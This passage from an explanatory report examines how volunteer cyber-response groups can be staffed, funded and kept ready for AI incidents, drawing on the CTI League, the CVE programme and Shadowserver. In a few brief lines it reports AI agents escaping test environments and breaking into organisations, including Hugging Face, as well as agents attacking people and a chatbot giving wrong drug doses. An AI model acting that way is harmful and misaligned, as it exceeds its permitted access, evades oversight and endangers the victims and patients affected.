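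The CTI League lasted longer. In its reply to the censorship accusations of November 2023, it said it had "substantially reduced" its operations since the pandemic but still supported efforts to protect healthcare.

A group can reasonably shrink when its emergency ends, but the next group then has to start again. Saxe wrote that the Coalition took two months to settle on a stable mission and structure, and that it would have protected more people if it had started with the contacts and software it had by the summer.

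### What volunteering costs

The pandemic was an unusually good time to recruit. Marc Rogers said in The World's *Fighting against cybercrime amid COVID-19* (2020) that he and his friends had thought a lot of security people had little to do. The Coalition volunteer from DomainTools remembered security teams "being stretched thinner than ever", and cited a survey in which 47% of respondents had been moved into general IT work. They could both be right, because people who worked harder than usual during the day still had nowhere to go in the evening. An AI incident probably won't coincide with a lockdown, so volunteers may be harder to recruit.

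Volunteers also need their employers' consent. According to the CTI League, many organisations let employees join such groups only if they act for themselves and don't speak for the company, and some write this into employment contracts. A member should get written permission before an incident and ask whether it covers working hours and incidents involving her employer's customers.

Saxe acknowledged that unpaid volunteers can't put the group ahead of their jobs and families, so he narrowed the Coalition's work to tasks that people could pick up and put down, such as submitting malicious domains, and left takedowns to others. An AI response group could divide its work the same way. Someone with a free hour could collect examples of a chatbot giving wrong drug doses, but tracking an agent from one service to another takes sustained work.

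Turnout also depends on the task. By the CTI League's own count, about 75% of the team that looked for vulnerable medical systems was active, compared with 38% of the disinformation team.

### The CVE catalogue

Volunteers depend on services that other people run and pay for. One of the most important is the CVE catalogue, which numbers vulnerabilities so that vendors, scanning tools and hospitals all use the same identifier for each one. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the catalogue, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, funds it.

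On 15 April 2025 MITRE confirmed that this funding would run out the next day. The website would stay up, but MITRE would add no new entries after 16 April, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). CISA extended the contract late that night, hours before it was due to lapse, according to a CISA spokesperson quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025).

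The extension lasted 11 months, and a longer arrangement has since replaced it. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that the programme used to compete for leftover money in CISA's budget but now appears to have a protected place in it. However, MITRE has refused to show the contract even to a member of the programme's board.

The catalogue is therefore safer than it was in April 2025, but it still depends on one agency. CISA wants to keep that role, and Andersen argued on its behalf in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*. The EU's cybersecurity agency has launched its own numbering scheme, and the security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the system faltered. A second catalogue would help if the first failed, but if both stay in use, responders may have to check whether two numbers refer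 to the same vulnerability.

Congress may write CISA's role in the programme into law. CISA may run the programme but has no specific legal duty to do so. A senior congressional aide said this makes it harder to hold the agency accountable. Nextgov/FCW's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026) describes an amendment to the annual defence bill that would place the programme within CISA and give it a 15-member board that includes researchers and foreign governments. A House committee allowed the amendment to go forward for consideration on 29 June, according to runZero, a security company. Officials warned in August that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December.

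The more immediate strain is the number of new entries. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) gives a forecast of 96,000 for 2026, or about 260 a day, as AI speeds up the search for vulnerabilities. In September, CISA published a plan to improve the records. Experts were sceptical, partly because the agency had not released baseline figures for measuring improvement (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). In October, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led CISA's response to vulnerabilities and sat on the CVE board, was leaving.

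The board is also discussing a pilot for frontier AI researchers within the existing system, which lets approved organisations assign vulnerability numbers themselves. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) lists duplicate findings and credit among the open questions.

A volunteer group can't take over a catalogue of this size if it fails, but it can list the outside services it relies on, find out who pays for each, and decide what it would use instead. The AI Incident Database belongs on that list, since it has depended heavily on a few contributors.

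### Organisations that last

Some groups have lasted by finding a regular funder or joining a larger institution. The Shadowserver Foundation began in 2004 as a group of volunteers and is now a non-profit with paid staff. It scans the internet for infected and vulnerable machines and sends free daily reports to the people responsible for them. But it nearly lost its servers in 2020, when Cisco, its main sponsor, withdrew in March and Shadowserver had until late May to find about $400,000 to move its equipment. Other companies and donors rescued it.

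Estonia set up its Cyber Defence League after the cyberattacks of 2007. The league is part of the country's volunteer defence organisation, so members train together and the defence budget supports them. Several American states also have civilian reserves. At first, Michigan's could deploy only after the governor declared an emergency, so it was little help to a town with an ordinary ransomware infection. A 2017 law removed that requirement and protected volunteers from most lawsuits.

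In university clinics, students help local organisations under their teachers' supervision. The Cyber Resilience Corps links these clinics with state reserves and other volunteer programmes. The University of California, Berkeley, and the CyberPeace Institute lead the Corps, according to CyberScoop's *Cyber experts call for supercharging volunteer network to protect community organizations*. Volunteers told its organisers that they didn't know who else was doing similar work and that organisations in need couldn't find them, so the Corps set up a website to bring them together.

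*Project Kaleidoscope* (Cleaveland, 2026) would expand these efforts with more volunteers, regional centres that provide security services below market cost, and partnerships with AI companies for early access to defensive models. It is so far only a proposal, and Cleaveland chairs the clinics' consortium, which would benefit from it.

The sizes of the Estonian and Michigan groups below are rough estimates.

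| Organisation | Size | Funding | Legal cover | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowserver | Small paid staff; reports go to thousands of organisations and about 200 national response teams | Donations, sponsors and government grants | Staff work for a registered non-profit, sometimes alongside police acting under court orders | Helped trace GameOver Zeus victims, though its share of the result is unknown |
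| Estonia's Cyber Defence League | A few hundred | Defence budget | Estonian law sets out its role | Mostly training and exercises |
| Michigan's civilian corps | About 100 | State budget | State law protects volunteers from most lawsuits | Few public accounts of its deployments |
| University clinics | Dozens of universities | Universities and donors, including Google | Usually an agreement between the university and the client | Organisations helped; little on attacks prevented |
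| Cyber Resilience Corps | Its members have deployed thousands of volunteers | Mostly its members' own funders | Depends on the programme that sends the volunteer | Better contact between groups; no measured effect on attacks |
| Project Kaleidoscope | None yet | None announced | None yet | None yet |

All the evidence of results is weak. Cleaveland cites a study in which water utilities with a human coach were three times more likely to finish a security programme than those working alone. This is a good argument for coaching, but finishing a programme doesn't prove that a utility can withstand an attack.

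Funding is often concentrated too. According to a speaker at an Aspen Digital event, Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist, has committed $100 million to American cyber civil defence. A programme that relies on one donor has the same weakness Shadowserver had in 2020.

Each form also has drawbacks in an AI incident. Estonian reservists have good legal cover, but an engineer in another country may hesitate when a unit of a foreign defence organisation asks her to disconnect a server. Students can help a small charity recover, but many are away in July, the month when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Shadowserver's paid staff work all year, but they specialise in networks and infected machines and would need pharmacists' help in an incident involving wrong drug doses.

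### How many volunteers a rota needs

The CTI League claimed to offer support around the clock, according to SecureWorld. Keeping two people on duty at all times takes far more volunteers than it might seem:

1. A week has 168 hours, so two people on duty at all times means 336 hours of work.
2. If each volunteer gives five hours a week, the group needs 336 ÷ 5 = 67.2, or 68 volunteers.
3. If only 70% turn up, it needs 336 ÷ (5 × 0.7) = 96.

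Even with 96 volunteers, the group would fall short in about half of all weeks, because 70% is only the average turnout. It would need about 108 to fill every shift in 19 weeks out of 20. This assumes that people miss shifts independently of one another, but in a large incident employers will call many of them in on the same night.

Nine paid staff working 40 hours a week could cover the 336 hours, with one or two more people for holidays and sickness. Staffing the evenings and having someone on call the rest of the time is probably more realistic for a volunteer group.

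Having members in different time zones reduces the need for night work, and the League had members in almost every one. But people with jobs are mostly free in the evening, and if each region covers five evening hours, the group needs at least five regions to cover all 24. Volunteers in Britain, Pakistan, eastern Australia and both coasts of North America could just about do this.

AI assistance could reduce the number of people needed on duty at any one time. A model can sort incoming reports, translate them, merge duplicates and summarise the night's events for the next shift. If this let one person do the work of two, the rota would need 168 hours a week, which is 34 volunteers at five hours each, or 48 if only 70% turn up. A second person should still be on call so that nobody has to decide alone whether to ask a company to disconnect a hospital's supplier.

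A model can't supply the trust that makes an engineer act on a phone call, or take responsibility if the request is wrong. It may also miss an urgent report. Attackers and people who file reports have AI too, so responders may spend the time a model saves on handling more incidents and reports.

The assistant may even become unavailable when the group needs it most. If the developer withdraws a model because its agents are attacking people, every response group that uses that model loses its assistant. The group should therefore have a second model from another developer, and enough people to work for a night without either model.

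### The open letter on cyber defence

In August 2026 more than 100 organisations signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months and that defenders had limited time to prepare. The number of signatories later passed 150, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*.

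The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Hugging Face, major banks and many security companies. A list of 128 of them contains no hospital, water utility or volunteer response group, although the letter repeatedly mentions hospitals and water utilities as needing help.

| Group | What the signatories ask it to do |
|---|---|
| Every organisation | Treat cyber defence as an immediate priority and fix the most dangerous weaknesses |
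| Security companies and technology partners | Test defences continuously, share threat information, and help operators of critical infrastructure install AI tools and check fixes |
| Governments | Coordinate the response, fund essential services that can't afford to act, and expand trusted access to AI models |
| Frontier AI companies | Provide model access, "significant funding", training and hands-on support |

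These are requests, and nobody has promised a particular sum or set a deadline. A hospital can't tell from the letter which company will help it, or when. The letter could still be useful because its signatories endorsed specific kinds of help. A volunteer group could write to one of them, quote the passage on hands-on support, and ask for a named engineer who will answer the phone at night.

The letter contains very little about AI failures. Crellin (2026), in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, linked it to concern about AI models that had escaped test environments and broken into organisations. It doesn't mention those break-ins, even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face all signed it. Its most relevant advice is that AI companies should make agents traceable and accountable and share good monitoring practices. Traceable agents would have saved Hugging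 Face several days of uncertainty. But the signatories don't ask developers to report their own incidents or warn the victims, and nothing in the letter would help a patient who had been given the wrong dose by a chatbot.

### A readiness test

A group can test its readiness in a weekend, and should repeat the test at least twice a year because people change jobs. The time limits below are suggestions.

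1. **Contacts that answer at night.** Tell the group's contacts that a test call is coming at some point in the next month. Then call each of them at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, their time. At every service, somebody who can suspend an account should answer within half an hour.
2. **An agreed lead.** Ask five members separately who is in charge tonight, and who takes over if that person is asleep or works for the company involved. All five should give the same two names.
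3. **A rehearsed scenario.** Suppose an agent has accounts on three services and a hospital's stolen passwords, and nobody knows who runs it. Members should write the actual requests, while one of them plays a company that refuses to help. A second exercise should involve a chatbot that gives wrong doses, because closing an account won't stop that.
4. **A vetted tool.** Give the group's approved AI model a sample attack log containing a few known events, then do the same with the backup. Both should analyse the log without refusing, and a member should check that neither missed an event or invented one.
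5. **A rule for standing down.** The lead's authority should end after two weeks unless members vote to extend it. When the response ends, members should delete victims' data that investigators don't need and cancel any shared passwords. If some of the work has to continue, as the blocking of Conficker's domain names did, the group should hand it to an organisation that can pay people to do it.
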